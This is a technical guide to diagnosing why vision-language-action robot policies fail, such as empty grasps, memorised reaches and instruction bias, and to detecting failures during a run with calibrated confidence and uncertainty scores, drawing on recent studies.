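Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the scenes and instructions given to VLAs trained on LIBERO, whose standard test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in position. They told a policy to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and then removed the bottle. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place, and the gripper closed on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm followed nearly the same path.

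The image contained no bottle to misread, so the reach looks like a memorised motion. Zhou and colleagues illustrate these cases with single episodes and give no counts, so it is unclear how often they occur. But they measured success rates in their tests with moved objects. The rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units.

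But memory rarely explains the whole movement. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced the target's pixels with background in *VLA-Trace*, and π0.5's success rate fell by 76 points on average. That would not happen if the policy only replayed a memorised movement. Masking the target did little harm in LIBERO-VPro, but some of the masks there were much milder. Most likely, memory brings the arm into the right area and the images guide the last few centimetres.

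Ten runs without the target are usually enough to see a pattern. If the gripper closes where it did in the failed run, the tester can stop looking for a misread object. If the arm wanders or stops, or the gripper never closes, the object's image affected the movement, and the policy may still have misread it. In a mirror scene, removing the object also removes its reflection, so a policy that keeps reaching into the mirror is not aiming at a reflection.

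### Step 2: Test whether the instruction overrides the image

A policy may locate an object correctly and still send the arm elsewhere, because the instruction's wording can trigger a learned movement. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs for this by either moving the target and keeping the instruction, or keeping the scene and requesting a different object in it. After each change, they recorded where the gripper first closed.

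| What guides the arm | Target moved, same instruction | Same scene, different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene as a whole | Closes at the target's old place | Closes at the original target's place |
| The words of the instruction | Closes at the target's old place | Closes where the requested object stood in training |
| The object in the image | Closes on the target | Closes on the requested object |

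OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA followed the scene, while π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 followed the instruction. After the target moved, five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position. The exception, π0.5, reached the target in 42 of 200 episodes.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found similar behaviour in world action models and on real robots when they kept the scene fixed and asked for another visible, reachable object.

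| Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies had used the instruction to some extent. On LIBERO's Goal suite, replacing it with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang and colleagues could also identify the requested object from the networks' internal values with high accuracy.

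The two studies seem to disagree about π0.5, which reached for the scene's original object in one and followed the instruction in the other. They may have used different trained versions of the model. The requested object may also have often been, during training, in the spot where the original object now stood, so both explanations would predict the same reach. Testers can separate the explanations by requesting an object whose location in training was far from the original object's current position.

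Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside π0.5, whose network passes information between words, image patches and movements through an operation called attention. The instruction can influence the movement by two routes. On the grounding route, the network uses the object's name to mark the matching image patches, then uses those patches to produce the movement. On the direct route, it uses the words to produce the movement without going through the image. Zhang and colleagues moved the target, then blocked each route in turn. They counted reaches more strictly this time, leaving out doubtful ones.

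| Route blocked in π0.5 | Episodes that reached the moved target |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Grounding route | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route | 64 of 200 |

The increase from 29 to 64 is the most informative result, because general damage to the network would hardly make the robot better at finding things. π0.5 had located the moved object in many of these episodes, but the direct route pulled the arm back to the old place. Blocking the direct route did no harm when the object was in its usual place, and the gripper still reached it in 199 of 200 episodes, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

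This finding also suggested a repair. Let v be the push that flow matching gives the noisy movement at each step, g the change in v due to the grounding route, and d the change due to the direct route. Zhang and colleagues replaced v with

v + 5g − d,

which strengthens grounding and removes the direct influence. On LIBERO-PRO's Object scenes with moved targets, successful reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. They supplied no object positions and did not retrain the model, so it must already have had usable information about where many of the objects were.

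Not every such failure has this cause. In π0, neither cut produced any reaches to the moved target, and attention from the object's name did not follow the object. π0.5 had the same problem with a bottle of barbecue sauce, and the repair did not help there. These failures look identical to the others in behaviour, so the behavioural test can show that the arm returns to a trained place, but not whether the model also failed to locate the object.

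### Step 3: Check whether the robot carries on after a failed grasp

Some robots close the gripper on air, travel to the destination and open the gripper there, as if they had been carrying something. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this state hallucination, meaning that the policy keeps acting on a robot-object state it never achieved. The paper distinguishes three kinds.

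| Kind | What counts | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | The gripper closes in free space without touching the target | 70.0% | 39.0% |
| Transport | After a failed grasp, the gripper stays closed and moves toward the destination without the object | 38.0% | 7.6% |
| Place | The gripper opens at the destination without having held the target | 16.0% | 1.9% |

Each percentage is the share of runs with at least one such event. Lee and colleagues detected the events from the true positions of the robot and object in simulation, and from visible contact on the real robot. A grasp that touches the object and then slips does not count as a grasp hallucination. OpenVLA ran on LIBERO-Plus and π0.5 on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, so the columns do not show which model is more prone to these errors.

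Diagnosis should separate the grasp kind from the transport and place kinds. A gripper may close early because the policy misjudged the distance, so early closing alone doesn't show that the policy treats the object as held. The transport and place kinds do suggest this, provided the policy has received a new image since the grasp. A policy that executes 50 steps per image may carry an empty gripper some way before it receives another image. The log should therefore include the time of each new image.

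A pause can also trigger an empty grasp. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, researchers froze MolmoBot's arm for several actions while it was reaching, and the share of steps that commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. When they froze the arm during placing, the share fell by 68 points. They suggest that the arm in the demonstrations usually stands still while the gripper opens or closes, so the model treats stillness as a cue to open or close the gripper. If the arm stalled before an empty grasp, for instance because it was pressing against a mirror, the stall may have caused the gripper to close.

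Lee and colleagues also identified internal features that were more active in hallucinated failures than in other runs, and retrained the models to suppress them and strengthen features linked to success. Averaged over both models, the share of runs with a hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, or to 36.8% with suppression alone. This is fair evidence that the suppressed features contribute to hallucination, although retraining can change much else in a network.

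### Step 4: Check the action generator

Even with a perfect reading of the scene, a policy can produce a movement that the robot cannot carry out. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define an action hallucination as an action that breaks physical laws or the constraints of the environment, such as a path through a solid obstacle. Its probability in state s is

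H(s) = Pr[f(s, π(s, z)) = 0],

where z is the random noise that the generator starts from, π(s, z) is the resulting action, and f is 1 for a physically valid action and 0 for an invalid one. An empty grasp is physically valid, so it falls outside this definition. Soh and Lim use the broader term "plan hallucination" for a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or misses the goal.

Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and a cup, and the gripper can pass it on the left or on the right. Diffusion and flow matching generate a movement from random noise, and a small change in the noise produces a small change in the movement. If some noise values lead left and others lead right, some values in between must lead through the middle, where the bottle is. Better perception can't remove these movements, because they occur even when the generator has all the relevant information about the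 scene.

Soh and Lim also derive a lower limit on how often this happens. For two equally likely routes, and ignoring a small correction for extreme noise values, it works out to

H ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1,

where W is half the width of the forbidden gap, L is how fast the movement can change as the noise changes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With W/L = 0.1, at least 8% of movements are invalid. With W/L = 0.01 the limit is only 0.8%, so a generator that switches abruptly between routes may almost never hit the bottle. A policy that always goes left avoids the problem entirely. The argument covers generators with continuous outputs and does not apply to OpenVLA's choice among 256 bins.

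A separate argument is that when a task tolerates only tiny errors, the generator must concentrate nearly all its movements in a very thin region. If a peg has to be positioned precisely in three directions, halving the tolerance in each makes the required concentration eight times as high. A generator that can't concentrate its movements this much will scatter them around the right place.

An investigator can test the generator by computing about 50 movements from the image taken just before the error, each with different noise, without moving the robot. If the movements all end at the same wrong place, this mechanism is a less likely cause. If they scatter around the right place, that suggests a lack of precision. Two clusters with a few movements in between fit the bottle example, but a policy that wavers between a cup and its reflection could also produce them. Repeating the test with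 an image from a matched control without the mirror helps to tell these two cases apart, because any in-between movements that still appear cannot be due to a reflection.

The theory shows that some generators must produce invalid movements, but it can't be used to determine whether one of them caused a particular failure. It is still a reason to run this check before blaming perception for a collision.

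### Step 5: Look inside the model

Researchers can often estimate a physical quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, by training a simple formula called a probe. In MolmoBot, a probe estimated the distance to the target with an error of about 1.3 centimetres when the gripper was within 15 centimetres of it, and about 3.6 centimetres when it was further away. Suppose a gripper reaches for a glass and closes in the wrong place. If the probe also locates the glass there, the model probably misread the scene. If the probe locates the glass correctly, the fault probably lies in how the model used the information.

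However, a quantity can be readable from the activations without affecting the movement. Editing the activations tests whether it does. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses what happens after an edit to distinguish belief states from command states. A belief state encodes the model's estimate of the current situation, such as the angle of the wrist, while a command state encodes what the robot should do, such as close the gripper.

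Suppose the wrist is at 0 degrees and the task requires 30. If an edit makes the belief state encode 20 degrees, the policy turns the wrist by only the 10 degrees that seem to remain, so the command shifts in the opposite direction to the edit. In MolmoBot, a single edit changed the next commanded rotation by about a third of a degree in the opposite direction for every degree edited. Repeating the edit at every decision left the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle.

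Editing a command state changes the action directly. To find the gripper's command state, the researchers worked backwards from the output, searching for changes in the activations that would flip the gripper command without affecting the arm's joints. About 70% of the variation in these changes was along a single direction. Adding only that direction to the activations flipped the command but also disturbed the arm somewhat.

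The editing experiments covered the wrist and the gripper. To study a case where the model misjudges the position of a glass, a tester would need to run the same kind of experiment on the target's position. A probe trained on ordinary scenes may also fail in front of a mirror even if the policy does not, so as a control, the tester should first check that the probe gives correct answers for an opaque object in the same scene.

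Another approach is to block connections and see whether the robot can still do the task. Shi and colleagues did this in every layer of π0.5 and OpenVLA, with 200 episodes per suite. The table shows success rates on LIBERO's Object suite and on its Long suite, whose tasks have several parts.

| Blocked connection | π0.5, Object | π0.5, Long | OpenVLA, Object | OpenVLA, Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
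| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Image to movement | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |
| Instruction to movement | 98.0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between image and instruction | 71.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between image and instruction, and instruction to movement | 46.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5 depends heavily on the image while it generates movements, whereas OpenVLA needs direct access to the instruction. But the Long column for π0.5 contains a warning. Blocking the exchange between image and instruction reduced success to zero, yet blocking a further connection on top of that brought it back to 71.5%. The exchange therefore can't be strictly necessary for these tasks. The first cut probably left the instruction in a form that misled the rest of the network, and the second cut shielded the movement from it. Shi and colleagues themselves caution against equating failures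 forced in this way with natural ones.

Explanations generated from internal features also need checking. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a language model described π0.5's failures from a record of such features. Its answers matched the record 75% of the time, but its failure category matched the simulator's for only 33% of the detected failures. The record lacked the information needed to tell the categories apart, so even answers faithful to it often gave the wrong category.

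### Models that name an action in words

An agentic policy reasons in text, so a tester can ask the model what it would do with an object. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (Sattigeri, 2026) showed eight VLMs pictures of 19 objects and asked which motion a robot should apply. The models scored between 16% and 47%, while always answering "pull" would have scored 53%. "Push" was correct for eight of the objects, but the models chose it only once in 64 chances.

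When shown a camera, the models described how to pick it up, but the expected answer was to press its button. When Sattigeri named the part in the question, scores rose to between 68% and 95%, and every model answered "push" for at least seven of the eight objects, so the earlier errors did not come from a lack of knowledge about pushing. He concluded that the models' main weakness was picking out the relevant part. However, the question also contributed to the errors, because it did not say what the robot was supposed to achieve, and picking up a camera is a reasonable answer.

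Sattigeri also reports two errors in his own measurements. A separate test of whether models could point to the right spot accepted any answer within a distance of 15% of the image's diagonal from that spot. Because the objects sat near the middle of the pictures, always pointing at the centre scored 93% on photographs. He had also derived the correct action for each object from the geometry of its moving parts, but his rule was wrong for 4 of the 19 objects, including a keyboard key that it labelled "pull". He caught both errors by comparing his results with trivial alternatives.

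His follow-up, *GroundBench* (2026), weakens the original conclusion. Three OpenAI models received either the part's location in the image or its name.

| Information given | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 26% | 26% | 53% |
| Name only | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Always the commonest action | 53% | 53% | 53% |

Giving the models the part's location did not lift any of them above the trivial answer. Giving them its name did, but the names included categories such as "slider button", which reveal the action. When Sattigeri removed the image and kept the name, GPT-5's correct answers rose from 13 to 17 out of 19. In one condition, however, where GPT-4o mini had both name and location, its correct answers fell from 16 to 9 without the image, so it may have used the image to some extent.

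A tester who questions an agentic policy after a failure should ask each question with and without the image. If the answers are equally good, the tester learns little from them about what the model can see.

### Can anyone verify that a VLA reasons about physics?

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody can currently verify this. In their account, a VLA has to interpret the objects and the instruction, then choose movements that suit properties such as mass and friction. A success rate measures both abilities together. It also cannot show where an ability came from, because an object missing from the robot data may have appeared in the web images used in pretraining. Benchmarks contain only feasible instructions, so they cannot test whether robot training has destroyed a model's ability to recognise infeasible ones.

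Chen and colleagues are right about success rates, and the absent bottle is a good example. A policy that replays a motion can score the same on LIBERO as one that finds the bottle. But the claim in the paper's full title that VLAs "cannot be verified" to perform physical reasoning is broader than its argument, which covers only current evaluation methods. Chen and colleagues propose better methods, such as changing an object's pose or the friction of the surface while keeping the instruction and the type of object fixed. Tests that change only the request and keep the scene fixed already separate some of the causes, as does the matte panel in the mirror benchmark.

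Chen and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the VLM inside a VLA cannot encode physical properties, because still pictures and text do not show the consequences of actions. That may hold for the original VLM, but robot training adds sequences of images and movements. In MolmoBot, a probe on the VLM's activations detected with 91% accuracy whether the gripper was touching the target. It still did better than chance when the researchers teleported the object to make contact happen at unusual moments. However, contact is often visible, while mass and friction usually are not, so the argument still stands for those two properties.

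Testing for mass needs care because a policy without force sensing cannot detect that one of two identical-looking cups is much heavier until it lifts them. A poor first lift therefore shows only that the policy lacked this information. A fairer test would mention the weight in the instruction, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or check whether the grip changes on the second attempt.

A tester can measure perceptual grounding errors without first settling whether the model reasons about physics. For example, a robot may correctly identify a glass and be able to hold it firmly but still reach 4 centimetres short, and the tester can measure that distance directly.

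### One failed run, from start to finish

In an invented example, MolmoBot has to put a clear tumbler on a shelf. The gripper closes 4 centimetres short of the tumbler, rises, travels to the shelf and opens. The robot never tries again, so the empty grasp is the error to explain.

The tester removes the tumbler and runs the policy ten times. The arm slows over the table and closes the gripper in only two of the runs, at different spots. This makes a memorised motion unlikely. The tester then puts the tumbler back, 30 centimetres to the left of its original position, and the gripper follows it but again closes 4 centimetres short. When the instruction asks for a mug on the same table, the robot picks up the mug. Neither the familiar scene nor the words of the instruction can explain the miss.

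After the empty grasp, the policy received six new images on the way to the shelf but continued anyway. The run contains grasp, transport and place hallucinations, as Lee and colleagues define them. The log shows no pause before the gripper closed, so a stall did not trigger the closure. The failure to react to an empty gripper is a separate fault that correcting the distance would not fix.

Next, the tester takes the last image before the gripper closed and computes 50 movements from it, each with different random noise. All of them end 3 to 5 centimetres short, so random noise does not account for the error. With a painted tumbler of the same shape in the same place, all 50 end within a centimetre of the right spot, so the generator can produce the correct movement.

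Finally, a probe for the distance to the target is correct to within a centimetre for the painted tumbler and 4 centimetres too short for the clear one. When the tester edits the activations to encode a distance 4 centimetres greater, the gripper closes around the clear tumbler. The model had misjudged the distance to the glass and used that estimate to guide the arm, so a perceptual error, spatial mislocalization, caused the empty grasp.

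## Using uncertainty estimates to catch errors during a run

Diagnosing the missed tumbler took dozens of reruns, a painted copy of the glass and access to the network's activations. A robot at work gets one attempt and doesn't know the tumbler's true position. Software can still calculate a risk score while the robot moves, for example from the probabilities the policy assigns to its actions or from its network's activations. If the score gets too high, the robot can stop, look again or call a person.

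### Calibration error

Suppose a policy reports how likely it is to succeed before each of 100 runs. It reports 0.9 for 50 runs and succeeds in 30 of them, or 60%. It reports 0.6 for the other 50 and succeeds in 28, or 56%. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by each group's share of the runs:

0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.56| = 0.17.

Real confidences take many values, so testers sort the runs by confidence and split them into bins of equal size.

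Confidence can have a low calibration error without helping to find failures. The policy above succeeded in 58 of 100 runs. If it had reported a confidence of 0.58 every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence could not have been used to tell which runs would fail. AUROC measures how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, and the confidence the policy actually reported gives only 0.52.

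The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The original reports score 0.289, and the constant report scores 0.244.

### Reading confidence from action tokens

OpenVLA computes a probability for each of 256 bins for each of the seven numbers in a movement, then picks the most likely one. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the seven chosen bins and use the result as the policy's confidence that it will complete the task. Training does not guarantee that this average is a good estimate of task success, because the probabilities apply to the next movement and not the final outcome.

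The experiment used four VLAs that output tokens, with 500 runs per LIBERO suite, and measured the models' confidence before the robot moved. Each table cell shows the success rate and the calibration error.

| Suite | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88.0%, 0.060 | 93.6%, 0.046 | 96.2%, 0.082 | 96.0%, 0.210 |
| Spatial | 82.8%, 0.088 | 86.0%, 0.113 | 97.2%, 0.162 | 89.4%, 0.099 |
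| Goal | 75.8%, 0.151 | 84.6%, 0.129 | 95.8%, 0.116 | 88.0%, 0.065 |
| Long | 53.2%, 0.381 | 77.2%, 0.175 | 93.2%, 0.134 | 67.4%, 0.184 |

A high success rate does not guarantee that a model's confidence is trustworthy. OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on the suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and Nora showed no such pattern, and Nora had its largest calibration error on its most successful suite. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the models differ because tokens in UniVLA and Nora stand for compressed codes, whereas each token in OpenVLA and MolmoAct corresponds to one direction of movement.

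OpenVLA's confidence became better calibrated until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or got worse. Once a bottle has fallen over, the true chance of success may be close to zero, but the policy can still assign a high probability to its next movement. It could do the same while moving an empty gripper to the shelf.

Zollo and Zemel also tried two ways to reduce calibration error. The first is a prompt ensemble. A language model wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction, and the researchers averaged the policy's confidence across them. The robot still followed the original instruction. Averaging lowered OpenVLA's calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. For the other three models, which they tested only on Spatial, the error changed by less than 0.01. Prompt ensembles are unlikely to expose a perceptual grounding error, such as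 mistaking a reflection for a cup, because every paraphrase comes with the same image.

The second method builds on Platt scaling, which converts a reported confidence c into a corrected one:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β)).

The tester chooses α and β to fit a set of runs with known outcomes. In the example above, α = 0.55 and β = −0.09 turn 0.9 into 0.60 and 0.6 into 0.56, which removes the calibration error on those 100 runs. The AUROC stays at 0.52 because the order of the runs doesn't change.

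Zollo and Zemel's action-wise version of Platt scaling fits a separate α and β for each of the seven numbers in a movement and averages the corrected confidences. Fitting them separately makes sense because calibration error differed by up to a factor of two across the seven numbers. This version gave lower calibration error than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases.

All these results come from simulated scenes similar to the training data. Platt scaling relies on the relation between confidence and success staying the same. If someone puts a mirror behind the table, the policy may succeed less often at the same reported confidence, and the α and β fitted earlier will then overstate its chance of success.

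### Confidence without token probabilities

Flow-matching policies such as π0.5 have no token probabilities to average, so *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal values, in two stages.

In the first stage, software assigns a random list of 64 coin flips, each +1 or −1, to every moment in a set of successful demonstrations. A small network learns to predict each list from the VLA's internal values, the joint state and the step number. If a situation occurred only once, the network can memorise its list. If it occurred n times with n different lists, the best prediction is their average, and the expected square of each entry is 1/n. This value is 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen 100 times, so large outputs indicate unfamiliar situations.

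The second stage uses Platt scaling to turn this score into a probability of success. It needs runs with known outcomes, about 50 per suite for π0.5. The table shows averages over three LIBERO suites.

| Method, π0.5 | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on internal values | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
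| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

As in the worked example, the constant report had the lowest calibration error and was useless for finding failures.

The AUROC of 0.876 may overstate how well the score detects failure, because some of it may reflect elapsed time. Huang and colleagues read the score halfway through each run, which is later in failed runs because they usually last until the time limit. They used the highest score up to that point, so failed runs had more steps in which to reach a high value. The network also receives the step number as an input.

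A handover experiment with VLAConf gives a rough idea of how well a trigger at a fixed time can work. When the estimated risk was high, a more reliable policy took over from π0.5 for up to four action chunks. Using VLAConf to choose 10% of 300 runs for help raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%. The fixed-time trigger achieved 91.0% with help in 9% of runs. With more help, it did better than VLAConf, with 94.0% success compared to 92.0%. Both differences between the triggers could be due to chance.

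Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf on a real arm. The last column shows the Brier score that would result from reporting the task's final success rate for every run.

| Task | Successes | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, constant report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

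The constant report was chosen with knowledge of the outcomes, which gives it an advantage. Even so, these scores are little evidence that VLAConf could predict which of the real runs would fail.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A risk score needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. One way to set it is conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded N successful runs under normal conditions and noted the highest risk score in each. For a target false-alarm rate q, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these peaks, where

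k = (N + 1)(1 − q), rounded up.

They used 50 successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives k = 49, so the threshold is the second-highest peak. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51 peaks. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. A 5% target requires at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer, k is larger than the number of runs.

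Using each run's peak uncertainty matters because false alarms accumulate over many decisions. If a run contains 30 decisions and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of successful runs will have at least one.

This guarantee covers only successful runs and gives no minimum for the share of failures the alarm catches. Lee and Har point out that it also holds only while conditions stay the same. If the robot faces a mirror, for example, even successful runs might exceed the threshold.

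### Learning from failed runs

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that π0-FAST's internal activations moved into the same region when the policy was failing, even on different tasks. They trained a small network, SAFE, to turn the activations from a policy's last layer into a failure score. Training requires labels for whether each run succeeded, but not for when it failed. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold, which changes during the run.

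The table compares AUROCs on tasks that were not in SAFE's training data. SimplerEnv is a set of simulated scenes modelled on real robot data.

| Risk score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.538 | 0.694 | – | – |
| Disagreement among 10 sampled actions | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.679 |
| Distance to earlier successes and failures | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.703 | 0.713 |
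| SAFE | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 |

SAFE averaged 0.780 and disagreement among sampled actions averaged 0.708, but more than half of this gap comes from SimplerEnv. With π0 on LIBERO, disagreement did slightly better. SAFE adds much less computing time, under a millisecond per decision, whereas sampling ten actions made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

In two of the illustrated runs, SAFE raised an alarm only after the gripper had missed the object and the policy had gone on to the placing movement. SAFE can therefore catch a robot that carries on with an empty gripper, but these alarms came too late to prevent the missed grasp. Gu and colleagues report that other alarms may come before the failure.

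### Disagreement between slightly different models

Sampling actions with different random noise shows how much one fixed model's output varies. It may not show whether training taught the model enough about the scene. Uncertainty from what a model has not learned is known as epistemic uncertainty. Lee and Har separate it from the model's own randomness with a standard identity:

Var(a) = E[Var(a | θ)] + Var(E[a | θ]),

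where a is the action and θ stands for the model's weights. The first term is the average spread of actions within one model. The second is the epistemic part, the spread between models that fit the training data about equally well.

Training several large models is expensive, so Lee and Har make small random changes to one. They replace a weight matrix W with

W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ,

where A and B contain random numbers in 64 columns each, d is the number of inputs to W, and σ sets the strength of the change. In π0.5 they change only the VLM. The original model and four altered copies then compute a movement from the same image and the same noise. The variance among the five movements, averaged over the last five decisions, is the risk score. The robot executes only the original model's movement.

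Lee and Har tested this on 6,000 runs from LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark in which policies kept reaching for where objects had been before they were moved. The altered models had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampled actions, and did better in all 12 groups of scenes.

The largest difference was on the Object suite with moved objects, where π0.5 succeeded in 21% of runs. Altered models had an AUROC of 0.640 and sampled actions had 0.484. An AUROC below 0.5 means that sampled actions tended to disagree slightly less in failed runs than in successful ones. This would happen if the samples often agreed on the wrong place, but Lee and Har do not report where the samples pointed.

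In an experiment on a real robot arm, π0.5 was trained to pick up a green cup and tested on a black one, succeeding in 30 runs and failing in 20. The detector using altered models scored 0.862, and the one using sampled actions scored 0.803. A detector that measures only how unfamiliar the policy's internal values are scored 0.948, although 50 runs are too few to rank the methods reliably.

The method needs no training, but its strength σ has to be tuned. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. At 0.3 on the real arm, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so a tester needs some failed runs to choose a safe value.

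### Measuring how unfamiliar the scene is

Another approach to epistemic uncertainty compares the current observation with the training demonstrations. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, do this with the internal values of SmolVLA. With a single training example, and ignoring a small correction, their score is

u = 1 − exp(−D²/ℓ²),

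where D is the distance between the two sets of internal values and ℓ is a length scale. The score is 0 at the training example, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. With many examples, a Gaussian process combines the distances. The method needs neither failed runs nor a second policy, and the fastest version took about one fiftieth of the time needed to compare two separately trained policies.

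Keller and colleagues can assign the score to a single camera or to the whole policy. The AUROCs in the table measure how well the score distinguishes changed observations from unchanged ones, not how well it predicts failure.

| Change | Main camera | Wrist camera | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dimmed to 40% before the run | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Main camera moved 4 cm and turned 6° before the run | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
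| Mild noise on both images before the run | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Light dimmed to 40% during the run | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Main camera bumped by 2 cm and 3° during the run | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Wrist image frozen for 60 steps during the run | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The whole-policy score barely detected the small bump during a run, although a 3-degree turn could shift a reach by about 5 centimetres at 1 metre away. The score for the main camera alone detected it somewhat better and also indicates which camera to check. A frozen wrist image, which looks normal, barely affected the wrist-camera score.

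Unfamiliar scenes are not always harmful. Mild image noise raised the wrist-camera score but did not lower success. Still, across all the changes Keller and colleagues made before a run, those that were easier to detect tended to lower success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79.

They also found a problem with the usual way of evaluating risk scores, which is that a score can do well across several tasks just by being higher on the hard ones. In their main experiment, the number of demonstrations for each task tracked success at least as well as any uncertainty score. Within a single task, their best score had an AUROC of only 0.61 for failures from ordinary starting positions. About 44% of the variation in those outcomes was between repeated runs from the same start, which no score calculated beforehand can predict. Most of the other AUROCs in this section pool several tasks, so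 they may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

### Taking the peak over a few seconds

A policy may be uncertain for only a few seconds of a failed run, so averaging uncertainty over the whole run can hide the failure. Suppose a failed run of 300 steps has an uncertainty of 1.0 except for 70 consecutive steps at 2.0, while a successful run stays at 1.3 throughout. The failed run's average is only 1.23, so the successful run looks more likely to have failed. Comparing each run's highest average over any 70 consecutive steps ranks them correctly, with 2.0 for the failed run and 1.3 for the successful one.

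Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenVLA in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's action tokens, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each bin. Entropy is zero when one bin has all the probability and highest when all bins are equally likely. The table shows AUROCs for failure.

| Suite | Average over the run | Highest 70-step average | Full method |
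|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Long | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain comes from using the highest 70-step window. Taking the highest single step did worse than the plain average, because successful runs also contain brief spikes. On the Long suite, windows of 50 to 90 steps (about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds) worked best. An alarm that needs several seconds of evidence may come after the gripper has closed. Longer runs also contain more windows, so run length may contribute to these results.

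The full method adds tuned weights for the seven numbers in a movement and for steps where a movement reverses direction, which Tang and colleagues regard as a sign of trouble. But on Object and Goal, tuning gave almost all the weight to steps without a reversal, so shaky motion is not a dependable warning sign.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. A detector catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes. It raises 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are real. It misses the other 10 failures.

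If the robot failed in 500 of 1,000 runs, the same detector would raise 400 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be real. Detectors therefore look more useful in tests with many failures than they would on a reliable robot. For half of the alarms to be real at the original failure rate, the detector could flag no more than about 4% of successful runs.

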